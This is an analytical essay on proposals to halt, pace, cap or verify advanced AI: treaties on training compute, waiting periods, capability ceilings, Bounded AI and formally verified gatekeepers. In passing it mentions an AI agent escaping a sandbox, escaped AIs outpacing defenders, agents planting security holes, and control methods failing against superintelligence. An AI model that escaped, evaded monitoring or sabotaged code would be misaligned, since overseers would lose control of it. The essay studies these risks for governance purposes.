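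Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that governments have mostly failed to invest in resilience. It requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a president can restrict a few companies with one order. They know of no concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support, such as audits and transparency. They also accept that an attacker, unlike a business, doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI before using it. An AI that escaped its developer wouldn't have to wait either, so the slow spread of AI through the economy gives defenders less time than it gives workers.

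In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan joined Rishi Bommasani to restate the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which also announced a nonprofit to pursue it. They sort people by how seriously they take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles that slow this transformation. Many AI chief executives take only the power seriously, and expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues say that some of the industry's strongest critics share this assumption, which is why they concentrate on slowing AI's capabilities. Another group takes only the obstacles seriously and defends existing institutions against change, for example by resisting self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. People in the "missing" quadrant take both seriously, and would reform institutions so that they can cope with powerful AI.

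For medicine, this means asking how to make drug trials faster, perhaps by replacing some tests with computer simulations. The same reform would speed up cures if AI were limited to tools, as Aguirre proposes, so it isn't by itself a reason to oppose stopping AGI. The argument against stopping AGI is that highly capable models will probably remain widely available whatever governments do, so resilience, "the most neglected component today", must become central.

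Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their tone more than their policy. In 2025 they called the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent and expected AI's role in AI research to grow gradually. By late 2026 they and Bommasani expected capabilities to keep improving quickly and planned to test how close AI was to automating AI research. Faster improvement leaves less time to build resilience, and advocates of a ban can point to evidence of it. Reason reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research.

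### Whether proof of control is ordinary regulation

Ball objected partly to the wording of the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed it, collected the early reactions in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, posting as thezvi. Ball said he would have stayed silent if the Statement had simply opposed superintelligence forever. A ban "until proven safe" troubled him because he couldn't see how the research needed for the proof could go ahead. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who had thought the condition was a concession to people like Ball.

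Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, agreed with Ball and called the Statement a "Stop AI" letter. Mowshowitz pointed out that Krishnan didn't expect even AGI to arrive soon. If Krishnan was right, a ban on superintelligence would stop almost nothing for years.

When Tegmark debated Ball, he presented the demand as ordinary product regulation. The law would create an equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and would not need to define superintelligence. If experts thought a system could plausibly cause harm, its maker would have to show that the harm was acceptably small. The maker of a very powerful system would also have to show that people could keep it under control. A company that couldn't meet these requirements would have to apply again when it could.

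Tegmark illustrated this with thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. A rule against drugs that cause missing limbs would be foolish, he argued, because the next drug might damage the kidneys. Regulators instead make the company measure all the side effects. He was wrong to say that thalidomide had more than 100,000 American victims. The FDA held up the drug's approval, and most of the roughly 10,000 affected children were born in other countries. The actual history supports his argument better, because the FDA prevented a disaster by asking for more evidence.

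Ball answered that Tegmark was now defending a licensing system, not a ban, and that even this would differ from ordinary regulation. Aviation regulators require positive statements about a plane's parts, such as the composition of a turbine blade, and about how the manufacturer manages risk. They don't require proof that the plane will never crash. Ball could not see what the equivalent statements would be for a system that can do almost anything. He argued that a regulator with authority over everything such a system can do would have power over most of the economy.

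Tegmark replied that he wanted numbers, not certainty. An aircraft maker can estimate the flight hours between failures, and a company that wants to build a nuclear reactor must calculate that a meltdown will happen less than once in 10,000 years. This largely answers the complaint about proving a negative, since engineers routinely support negative claims like the one about meltdowns. It doesn't answer Ball's point about parts, because engineers calculate the reactor figure by combining the failure rates of pumps and valves, and many researchers doubt that anyone can do the same for a large neural network. The advocates also disagree on the number. Tegmark's is a hundred times more lenient than the one in a million per year that his own institute gave in its February 2025 paper on standards.

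Ball also worried that early rules preserve early mistakes. The FDA's trials, for example, measure a drug's average effect on a large group of patients, which made sense when doctors thought of cancer as one disease. Scientists now believe each patient's cancer may need its own treatment, but an industry has grown up around the old trials and resists change. Ball would let standards for AI develop from experience over a decade or more and rely on lawsuits to deal with harm in the meantime. He conceded that lawsuits are no remedy for a catastrophe whose damage exceeds a company's assets, and said he might accept guarantees from AI companies about tests of their models.

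He also doubted that any leading company would release a model that seemed likely to overthrow the government. Tegmark replied that thalidomide's makers wouldn't have sold it either if they had known what it did. He added that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had spoken of a 15 to 25 percent risk and was still building more powerful models.

Whether Tegmark's rule is a ban depends largely on how dangerous the systems are. Tegmark and three students calculated that one popular method for controlling superintelligence would fail 92 percent of the time even in their most optimistic scenario. If that is right, no company could honestly pass, and the rule would in effect be a ban until someone found a better method. Ball put the chance of an AI takeover that kills large numbers of people at around 0.01 percent, so he should expect a fair regulator to approve most models. But 0.01 percent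 is one in 10,000, the same as Tegmark's yearly limit for a reactor meltdown, and a regulator would surely set a stricter limit for the loss of human control than for a meltdown. A company that shared Ball's optimism could therefore still fail the test, because it would have to prove that the risk was even lower than he thinks.

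## Proposals to slow or halt AI without limiting it to tools

Some people who share Tegmark's fear of superintelligence would halt large training runs by treaty, slow the arrival of stronger models, or cap how far AI may exceed human abilities. None of these measures requires AI systems to be narrow, so people could keep using general-purpose AI under any of them.

### A treaty to halt large training runs

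The most detailed plan for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Karnofsky criticised in 2012, when it was called the Singularity Institute. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. They expect that the treaty might have to last for decades.

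The treaty would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to open its code and data to inspection, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written permission from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs would need no permission. Further training of models that existed before the treaty would be limited to 10²³ FLOP.

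The upper limit on training computation is a thousandth of Aguirre's cap and a twentieth of what GPT-4 is estimated to have used. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous system. They would rather limit what a model can do, but they say nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

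Anyone who owns more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. That many chips could reach the lower threshold in about a week but would need two years to reach the upper one. Inspectors at these facilities would check that the chips were running existing models and not training new ones. One method is to slow the connections between chips, since training needs much faster connections than running a finished model.

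A limit on computation weakens as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, in a little over six years, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match one that uses 10²⁷ FLOP now. The treaty would therefore restrict research into better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Nobody could fund, publish or teach the research on the banned list, and governments would interview former AI researchers and track where they worked. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think the limit on computation would fail without it.

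Governments would enforce the treaty with sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyberattacks or military strikes on data centres.

Scher and colleagues compare their plan with four alternatives, in which governments license AI development, strengthen society's defences, build advanced AI together, or race ahead of their rivals. They reject these mainly because nobody, including a regulator, knows how to give advanced AI human values. They also doubt that defences can always keep up, since some technologies, perhaps including biological weapons, strongly favour the attacker. They group Aguirre's plan with their own, as plans that would prevent superintelligence until people are ready for it.

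The two plans share that aim but treat a careful developer differently. Aguirre would let a company release an AGI if the company could guarantee bounds on the risk. Under the treaty, even an excellent safety case would not entitle a company to train a general model above 10²⁴ FLOP. Governments might lift the restrictions after years of successful research on alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend), once experts agreed that the methods would work on superintelligence. The United States and China would each have a veto. In a 2026 conference version of the paper, Scher and colleagues present the treaty as a practical form of the prohibition in the *Statement on Superintelligence*.

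### Whether a halt avoids judging scope

For most systems, the treaty avoids the question of whether a system is narrow, because an inspector only has to count the computation used to train it. AlphaFold's training used less than the lower threshold of 10²² FLOP, so a similar tool would be legal. A new chatbot trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would be illegal however tightly its developer restricted it.

The question of scope returns when a narrow system needs a large training run. The treaty's technical body could exempt self-driving cars, medical technology and other activities it considered safe, even above the upper limit. But if a company wanted to use 10²⁵ FLOP to train a medical model on journals, textbooks and patients' records, the model might also be able to discuss many other subjects, and officials would have to decide whether it was really a medical system. Auditors would have the same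 difficulty applying Aguirre's safe harbour for narrow AI.

The research rules depend on scope even more. Scher and colleagues would permit and encourage work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, if it did not advance "general cognitive capabilities". But a more efficient method for training a protein model may also work for a chatbot, and the researcher may not know this in advance.

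The treaty's treatment of existing AI has become harder to apply since 2025. The treaty would let people keep using existing general models, because Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that these were too weak to speed up AI research much. They warned that once AI could automate much of that research, governments would have to control how people ran models as well as how they trained them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about summer 2026, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation. If he is right, inspectors would now have to check what people ask existing models to do. A request to repair some code might come from a bank or a secret AI project, and inspectors might not be able to tell which from the code alone.

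### Slowing the frontier

Other proposals would control when more capable AI arrives, which their supporters call pacing. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back international work on technical and political ways to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. The letter had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and more than 1,200 a day later, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

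The letter's signatories wanted governments to be able to slow AI, but didn't ask them to do it yet. OpenAI endorsed the letter in similar terms. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the company said that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to slow it.

A week later the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, published *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which describes its methods as tentative ideas from less than a week's work. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving the leading models. A regulator could enforce it by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers, leaving none for training.

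A looser version would reserve perhaps 70 percent of a company's computing power for customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving 5 percent for everything else, including developing better models. The company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the 25 percent, so it would gain little by hiding work on a stronger product there. Auditors therefore wouldn't have to decide which research was really about safety. The government would adjust the percentages as it measured what the models could do.

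Lifland and colleagues also suggest limiting the AI that companies use for AI research, perhaps to models that finished training at least nine months earlier. ControlAI would forbid an OpenAI engineer from using ChatGPT to improve OpenAI's next model, while Lifland and colleagues' rule would let the engineer use last year's version.

Lifland and colleagues would prefer to set a maximum level of risk, if governments could do this well. Independent assessors would use safety cases to judge whether a company stayed below it. As an illustration, they give a limit of less than 1 percent existential risk per month. A company at that limit would incur a risk of about 11 percent over a year, more than 100,000 times the annual limit for a reactor meltdown that the Future of Life Institute cites. The rule's effect depends heavily on the limit chosen. With a limit of one in a million, it might stop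 every advanced general model.

This method is the closest of the four to a bounded-operation rule, but it limits danger rather than tasks, so a general model would pass if the assessors found it safe enough. Lifland and colleagues like the incentives this creates, since a company might choose a safer algorithm even if it were ten times less efficient. They concede that risk estimates are subjective, which would make the rule easy for a hostile or incompetent government to misuse.

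### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei, who signed the July letter, has since proposed a law. He wrote in his September essay that pacing does not mean halting training. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous AI. By 2026 he believed an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, mandatory testing, outside evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing across the industry. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Amodei would let the government block a model's release, or its training and use inside a company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.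 Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, describes the fifth principle as a set of capability thresholds that a company could not cross without matching improvements in safety and security.

Under the speed limit, a company that had trained a significantly stronger model would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, which doesn't apply to safety and security work. It has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei, who calls this delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

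The waiting period would gain less time than Amodei wants. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added it to the AI Futures Project's model of how quickly AI might improve itself. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect was small because researchers could keep working with the previous AI model, which was only slightly weaker. These results depend on the forecasting model and cover only the wait. The thresholds, or a government order to stop training, could cause a much longer delay.

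Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and believes companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this optimism without arguing for it.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, disagrees about the pause. He would stop AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, and he names MIRI's treaty as one possible deal. If China were determined to race regardless, he thinks the United States should resume as slowly as it could without losing.

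Their disagreement is largely about how long alignment research will take. Lifland expects it to take many years, while Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A slowdown in the United States alone would use up that lead long before the research was finished. Lifland and colleagues had pointed out in August that a US slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy or steal. This would extend the lead, but hardly to many years.

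The mathematician Olle Häggström compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After reading about the 14-day wait, he decided that 50 had been too generous and changed it to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

A company could also stop training without waiting for a treaty. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a pause by one leading company. The company would move its staff to alignment and product work, and would resume training if no rival followed. This would harm the company far less than a permanent halt, but it would achieve little unless rivals responded.

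### A ceiling on how far AI may exceed people

Hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, a proposal by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman wrote in a statement that the limits could rise over time "as confidence in safety measures increases and as human capabilities grow" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

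Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned superintelligence "may also be beyond our control" if it were vastly beyond our understanding, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026). Aguirre makes a similar argument about AGI that obeys its owner, but he concludes that companies should not build it yet. OpenAI intends to keep building smarter AI and would limit how far the AI gets ahead of people. ControlAI would prohibit AI as soon as it surpassed people in general tasks.

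OpenAI suggests perplexity as a shared measure of how well a model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. If it gives the correct words an average probability (geometric mean) of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, as though it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a cap on ability would set a minimum perplexity. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

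Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea and published the company's figures. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also thinks a limit based on loss has drawbacks. Loss measures a model after the first stage of training, when it learns to predict text, so it doesn't reflect the later reinforcement learning that teaches the model to write code and solve science problems. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still make its finished product much more capable.

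Perplexity also does not measure whether a model can use the internet or spend money, which a limit on actions would cover. And because OpenAI wants a limit relative to people, someone would have to work out how large a lead over people each score represents.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They say only that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

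That fairly describes the principle's effect so far, since a company that agreed to it today would not know what it had promised not to build. The principle could still become strict, because it puts the burden of proof on developers, as a bounded-operation rule does, and a government could add a numerical limit and a penalty. OpenAI has some reason to want this. In September, after an agent escaped from a sandbox, the company temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models, which it says put it at a real disadvantage against competitors.

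### How the plans compare

The table compares these proposals with the two main tool-only plans.

| Plan | What officials would measure | Who must prove what | Whether today's general models stay legal | What would lift the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Dangerous capabilities, training computation and performance against remote workers | The developer must show what the system will and won't do | Only with an adequate safety case | An adequate safety case for that system; the ban on superintelligence would remain |
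| Aguirre | Autonomy, generality, intelligence and computation | The developer must justify a tier or safe harbour, and guarantee bounds for AGI | Many would, but the leading agents would need guaranteed bounds, and any above the caps would be illegal | A guarantee for an AGI below the caps; an international agreement for anything above them |
| Scher and colleagues | Training computation, use of chips and type of research | Countries must satisfy one another that nobody is training or researching in secret | Yes, with a limit on further training | Years of success in alignment research, and agreement between the United States and China |
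| Lifland and colleagues | Use of computing power, capability, age of the models used in AI research, or risk | The company must satisfy auditors and, under the last option, independent risk assessors | Yes, unless they exceed the risk limit | Depends on the option: looser rules, the passing of time or a strong safety case |
| Amodei | Risk, capability and time since training | The company must pass tests and match new capabilities with better safety | Yes, unless the government finds an unacceptable risk | The end of the waiting period, or sufficient gains in safety |
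| OpenAI | Capability relative to people, perhaps through perplexity | The company must demonstrate sufficient safeguards | Probably, though there is no first limit yet | Better safeguards and growth in human abilities |

Someone who uses a general chatbot at work might prefer the treaty to ControlAI's plan. The treaty is far stricter about new models, but it would let the chatbot stay, whereas ControlAI's regulator could withdraw it if it lacked a safety case. A company planning its next general model would prefer ControlAI's plan, because it could get a licence with good evidence, which would not exempt it from the treaty's limit.

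The treaty is also the only plan in the table that could work for years without anyone showing that an advanced general system is safe. Amodei's thresholds and OpenAI's ceiling both assume that companies will eventually be able to show this. If they never can, and regulators enforce the rules honestly, a plan meant to slow general AI would halt it at the first threshold.

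## Whether a general AI system could prove its bounds

A bounded-operation rule permanently bans general AI systems if no developer can ever show the limits of one. Otherwise, it is a difficult test. Some researchers think developers could pass it, either by building powerful systems that work in only one domain or by checking what a general system does against a mathematical description of its effects.

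### Confining a powerful system to one domain

Mateusz proposes "Bounded AI", a system whose effects may be very large but stay within a chosen domain, such as drug research, and obey further constraints inside it. The system must be capable enough in some areas to deliver much of what people hope to get from superintelligence, but too weak in others to cause a catastrophe. Mateusz calls the range between these two levels the "Goldilocks Zone of Capabilities" and admits that it may not exist.

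A developer would have to say how large the system's effects could be, inside and outside its domain, and whether people could interrupt them in time. The system counts as bounded if these answers are enough to infer that using it won't cause unacceptable damage. The less certain the developer is about the size of the effects, the stronger the evidence must be that people could stop them. Because all this requires a good understanding of the domain, Mateusz would not hand AI safety research over to such a system, except for parts that people can check.

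One example is an AI that plans operations and guides a surgical robot. It tries each plan on a digital model of the patient's body, shows the likely result of every movement before making it, and defers to the human surgeon when the outcome is uncertain and a mistake would be disastrous. Its developer would leave out most knowledge unrelated to medicine.

The other examples are harder to bound. An assistant built into a computer's operating system would tidy folders, fix formatting and install software. It has to understand computers well, but not well enough to get around its own restrictions. A programming agent has to write good software but must lack the ability to plant security holes. Removing that ability seems hard, because a programmer who knows how to avoid a security hole also knows how to leave one. The developer would have to rely on checking the agent's code, and Mateusz asks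 for formal guarantees or very extensive tests where the software is critical.

The proposal depends on an AI system being able to do some tasks well while remaining unable to do others. There was some evidence for this in early 2025, when OpenAI's o1 answered doctoral-level questions but couldn't play perfect tic-tac-toe, even after someone explained how. But nobody had designed that weakness, and the next model might not have it, so it would be a poor basis for a safety case.

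A deliberate weakness would be better. Mateusz discusses a proposal, which he doesn't treat as entirely serious, to train a scientific AI only on texts translated into Sumerian. People would communicate with it through a weaker AI that translates medical content and refuses to translate anything else. If the scientific AI escaped, it would struggle to manipulate people, and unexplained Sumerian on the internet would reveal its escape. But it might learn English once it was online.

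A reader asked how Bounded AI differed from corrigibility, which is an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. Mateusz replied that bounded systems would be too weak to need full corrigibility. One objection in the discussion was that, with current understanding, it seems hard to build an AI that reasons very well in a narrow domain but can't reason about how to take over the world.

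Even if the proposal works, each system would be strong in a few domains and weak in the rest. Powerful specialized systems could use it to pass a bounded-operation rule, but an AGI couldn't, because it is by definition strong in nearly every domain.

### Checking every output

The guaranteed safe AI approach of Dalrymple and colleagues could in principle apply to a general system, because nobody has to understand the AI itself. A verifier checks the AI's outputs and releases only those that pass. In one of the simpler examples, an AI designs sequences for a DNA synthesiser, a machine that builds DNA from a sequence of letters, and the law forbids the machine to make any pathogen on an official list.

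The world model describes the machine, which receives a string of the letters A, C, G and T and joins the corresponding chemical units in that order. The specification might be that no finished strand may contain more than 50 consecutive letters from any genome on the list. The verifier has to prove that the screening program will reject every order that would break this rule. Nobody could test all the possible orders, but a single proof can cover them, as a proof in arithmetic can cover every whole number. The machine would not make a listed pathogen even if the AI knew more biology than any human.

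The proof does not cover pathogens missing from the list. It also covers only one machine, so a customer could get around it by ordering short pieces from several machines and joining them. And the machine might not behave as the world model predicts. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps will hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a million per order, the guaranteed probability is 99 percent for 10,000 orders but only about 37 percent for a million.

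In a much more ambitious version, the verifier would show that the risk of harm from any sequence, including a completely new one, stays below a set bound. The world model would then have to connect molecules to disease, and the specification would have to define harm.

The word "guaranteed" can therefore mean very different things. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, which means no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every context. A handwritten rule about a limited property, such as the list of pathogens, is at level 3. They rank world models and verifiers on similar scales. A regulator who asked for "a guarantee" without naming a level on each scale would leave it unclear how strong the guarantee had to be.

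Proponents of tool-only AI concede that specifications become harder to write as systems become more general. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on who receives it and what that person does next. A developer could promise instead that the chatbot will never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but then somebody has to find out what it believes. Modelling people is also a problem, because a world model that predicted human behaviour accurately would itself be an AGI.

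The proposed alternative to predicting what each person will do is to list a range of things they might do and require the AI's action to be safe in every case. This could make the verifier extremely cautious, because for almost any useful email, some recipient might respond in a way that hurts someone. The verifier would have to block the email, or a human would have to decide which responses to leave out, and the guarantee would then depend on that decision.

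Dalrymple and colleagues offer two replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The first is that a dangerous AI would itself have to predict the world well enough to carry out complicated plans, so good models must be possible. That shows only that the AI would have such a model, not that people could read or check one. The second reply is better. Every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and writing them down in a world model at least lets a regulator dispute them.

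### Replacing the neural network with ordinary code

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes a more radical version of the idea, which its subtitle calls "the only path to controllable AGI". Tegmark and Omohundro argue that neural networks are valuable because they learn well, and that ordinary code could do the same work once the learning is over. AI would discover a method, write it as a program and attach a mathematical proof that the program obeys its specification. Powerful computers would run only programs with a valid proof.

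People would not have to trust the AI that wrote the proof, because a proof is easy to check even when it is hard to find. A checker for one of the standard proof languages takes only 300 lines of code. Other machines would also run only if given a proof. If terrorists asked an AGI to help them release a virus, they would have to get past the checks in the design program, the data centre's chips, the DNA synthesiser and the drones meant to spread the virus.

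Tegmark and Omohundro use Gödel's completeness theorem to argue that proof is the only path to safe AGI. The theorem implies that a statement has a proof if it is true in every situation its axioms allow. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof exists that a system is safe, there must be some way to make it unsafe, and a capable AGI may find it. The logic is sound, but a proof can exist and still be too long for anyone to find. A memory of only 300 bits has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe. A large neural network might therefore be safe but fail a bounded-operation rule because nobody could prove its safety.

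The plan also requires turning what a network has learned into code. The network could write the code itself, but Tegmark and Omohundro worry that only an AGI could do this well, and by then it might be too late. The alternative is to extract the learned method with interpretability tools, but the resulting code might not compete with the network. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used program for testing software, said he didn't think explicit software would outperform machine learning at what it does best. The history of AI so far supports him. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves point out that learned translators and chatbots beat anything people know how to program by hand.

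### How Britain's programme changed course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, set out in 2024 to put guaranteed safe AI into practice, with Dalrymple as programme director. It hoped to show that AI could do valuable industrial work under mathematical guarantees. Success would help build agreement that powerful AI should act on the world only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does. That agreement would have amounted to a bounded-operation rule for general AI.

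ARIA has since dropped much of this plan. It abandoned a competition to fund a team that would train specialised AI for the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general models were improving so quickly that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to the programme's software tools and later cancelled a second round of industrial demonstrations. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available.

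Nora Ammann took over as director and rewrote the programme's aims in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she says that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme, which has £59 million and runs until the end of 2027, now builds tools that let large numbers of AI agents write verified software. It is applying these tools first to cybersecurity, through eight projects that share £22 million and range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android phones.

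ARIA abandoned the gatekeeper for political and commercial reasons. Companies were already selling general models, and governments showed little sign of agreeing to hold them back. The decision was not a response to a failed attempt to verify a general model, so it is weak evidence about whether verification is mathematically possible. It is stronger evidence that a proof may arrive too late to affect which systems companies release.

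### What a proof about a program leaves out

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues in detail against relying on such proofs, because a proof applies to symbols, while the harm from AI happens in the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers proved that its software would not fail because of bugs in its own code, but they proved nothing about the landing itself or what would happen if a transistor broke. Roughly half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. By those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50 percent to about 40.

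Dickson is especially sceptical about proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless. He thinks this would require simulating the virus and an entire human body over several years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Scientists would also need to measure the body before they could simulate it. A team at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of one human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes.

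A reader objected that Dickson had attacked a far harder claim than his opponents needed, because proving that a machine cannot make certain listed pathogens does not require simulating anyone's body. The objection is correct for listed pathogens, but Dalrymple and colleagues also proposed to bound the risk from sequences in general, and Dickson's criticism of that proposal still holds.

Omohundro replied that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones so that proof is possible. When someone asked whether he could prove that a system like the human brain would always act safely, he said he was concentrating on infrastructure that AI could not break into, such as software without security holes. This aim is more modest and more plausible than proving an AGI safe.

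Another participant in the discussion explained that a programmer may be able to prove that a program does what its owner wants, but it is much harder to prove that the program never damages something elsewhere. A series of innocent requests could trigger an unknown bug in a stranger's database. To rule this out, the proof would have to include the code of that database and of every other system the program might contact, which could be millions of systems for a general agent with internet access.

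Hatfield-Dodds says that even a small neural network, with a few billion weights, is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. Ignoring how computers round numbers would simplify the problem, but the proof would then apply to a different program from the one that runs. He also thinks a world model only moves the problem, because the developer still has to convince people that the model matches reality.

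A proof also has to apply to the system in use. Dickson points out that the customer of an online chatbot can't tell whether the company is running the model that the proof describes. Ammann lists this among the problems her programme still has to solve. A regulator with inspectors in the data centre would be better placed to check than a customer, though Dickson doubts that AI companies would allow that access.

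Some sceptics believe the obstacles are permanent. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* reports a proof that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" (roughly, a system checking the meaning of its own behaviour) are NP-complete, so no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. But the result concerns the hardest cases. Chip designers regularly solve large examples of another NP-complete problem when they check their designs, partly because they can choose designs that are easy to check, whereas nobody chooses a neural network's weights to make them easy to check.

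*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubted that anyone could prove in advance that an AGI would keep to its goal, and added that such a proof might lose its relevance when physicists revised their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current physics is accurate under ordinary conditions, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. Our limited understanding of people and living cells is a much greater problem for these proofs than gaps in particle physics.

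### The proofs AI wrote in 2026

In 2023, finding the proofs looked like one of the hardest parts of the scheme, but it has since become much easier. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how its model Claude, working largely on its own for 11 days, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which had taken mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. The computer-checked proof has 13 million lines and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems.

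In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse, and had found bugs that went unnoticed for years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026) notes that this kind of verification had been too expensive for almost everyone.

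The claim is narrow. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 places where testers feed data into the libraries. For any input under 64 megabytes, the program will finish normally, without a crash or memory error. This holds within a mathematical model of a particular kind of processor running Linux. The work has all three parts of guaranteed safe AI: the modelled processor is the world model, "finishes normally" is the specification, and a proof checker is the verifier.

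These results support proofs about the code around an AI model much more than proofs about the model itself. Suppose Claude proved that the program running a chatbot never crashes. That program uses the model's weights to compute its output, and it could still print a recipe for nerve gas without crashing. The dangerous behaviour comes from the weights, and nobody has specified "gives no help with weapons" as precisely as "never crashes".

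The software that limits an agent's payments, by contrast, is ordinary code. A developer could specify that it never approves more than $100 a day and ask Claude to prove that the code meets that specification. The developer would have to write the specification, because a proof that the software never crashes wouldn't rule out its approving a million dollars. Ammann argues more generally that as proofs become easier to produce, people's trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which humans must check carefully.

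Ammann cites practical evidence that verified code resists attack. In an American military research programme, verified components withstood sustained attempts to hack real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. However, the attackers were human, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that hackers have defeated some verified systems by exploiting the hardware they run on.

### Evidence about the model itself

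A developer who can't prove what a model will do may instead try to show that the model lacks a dangerous ability. Tests can support that claim only if the model fails them, and leading models now pass most of the tests that people know how to write. METR reported in November 2026 that capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

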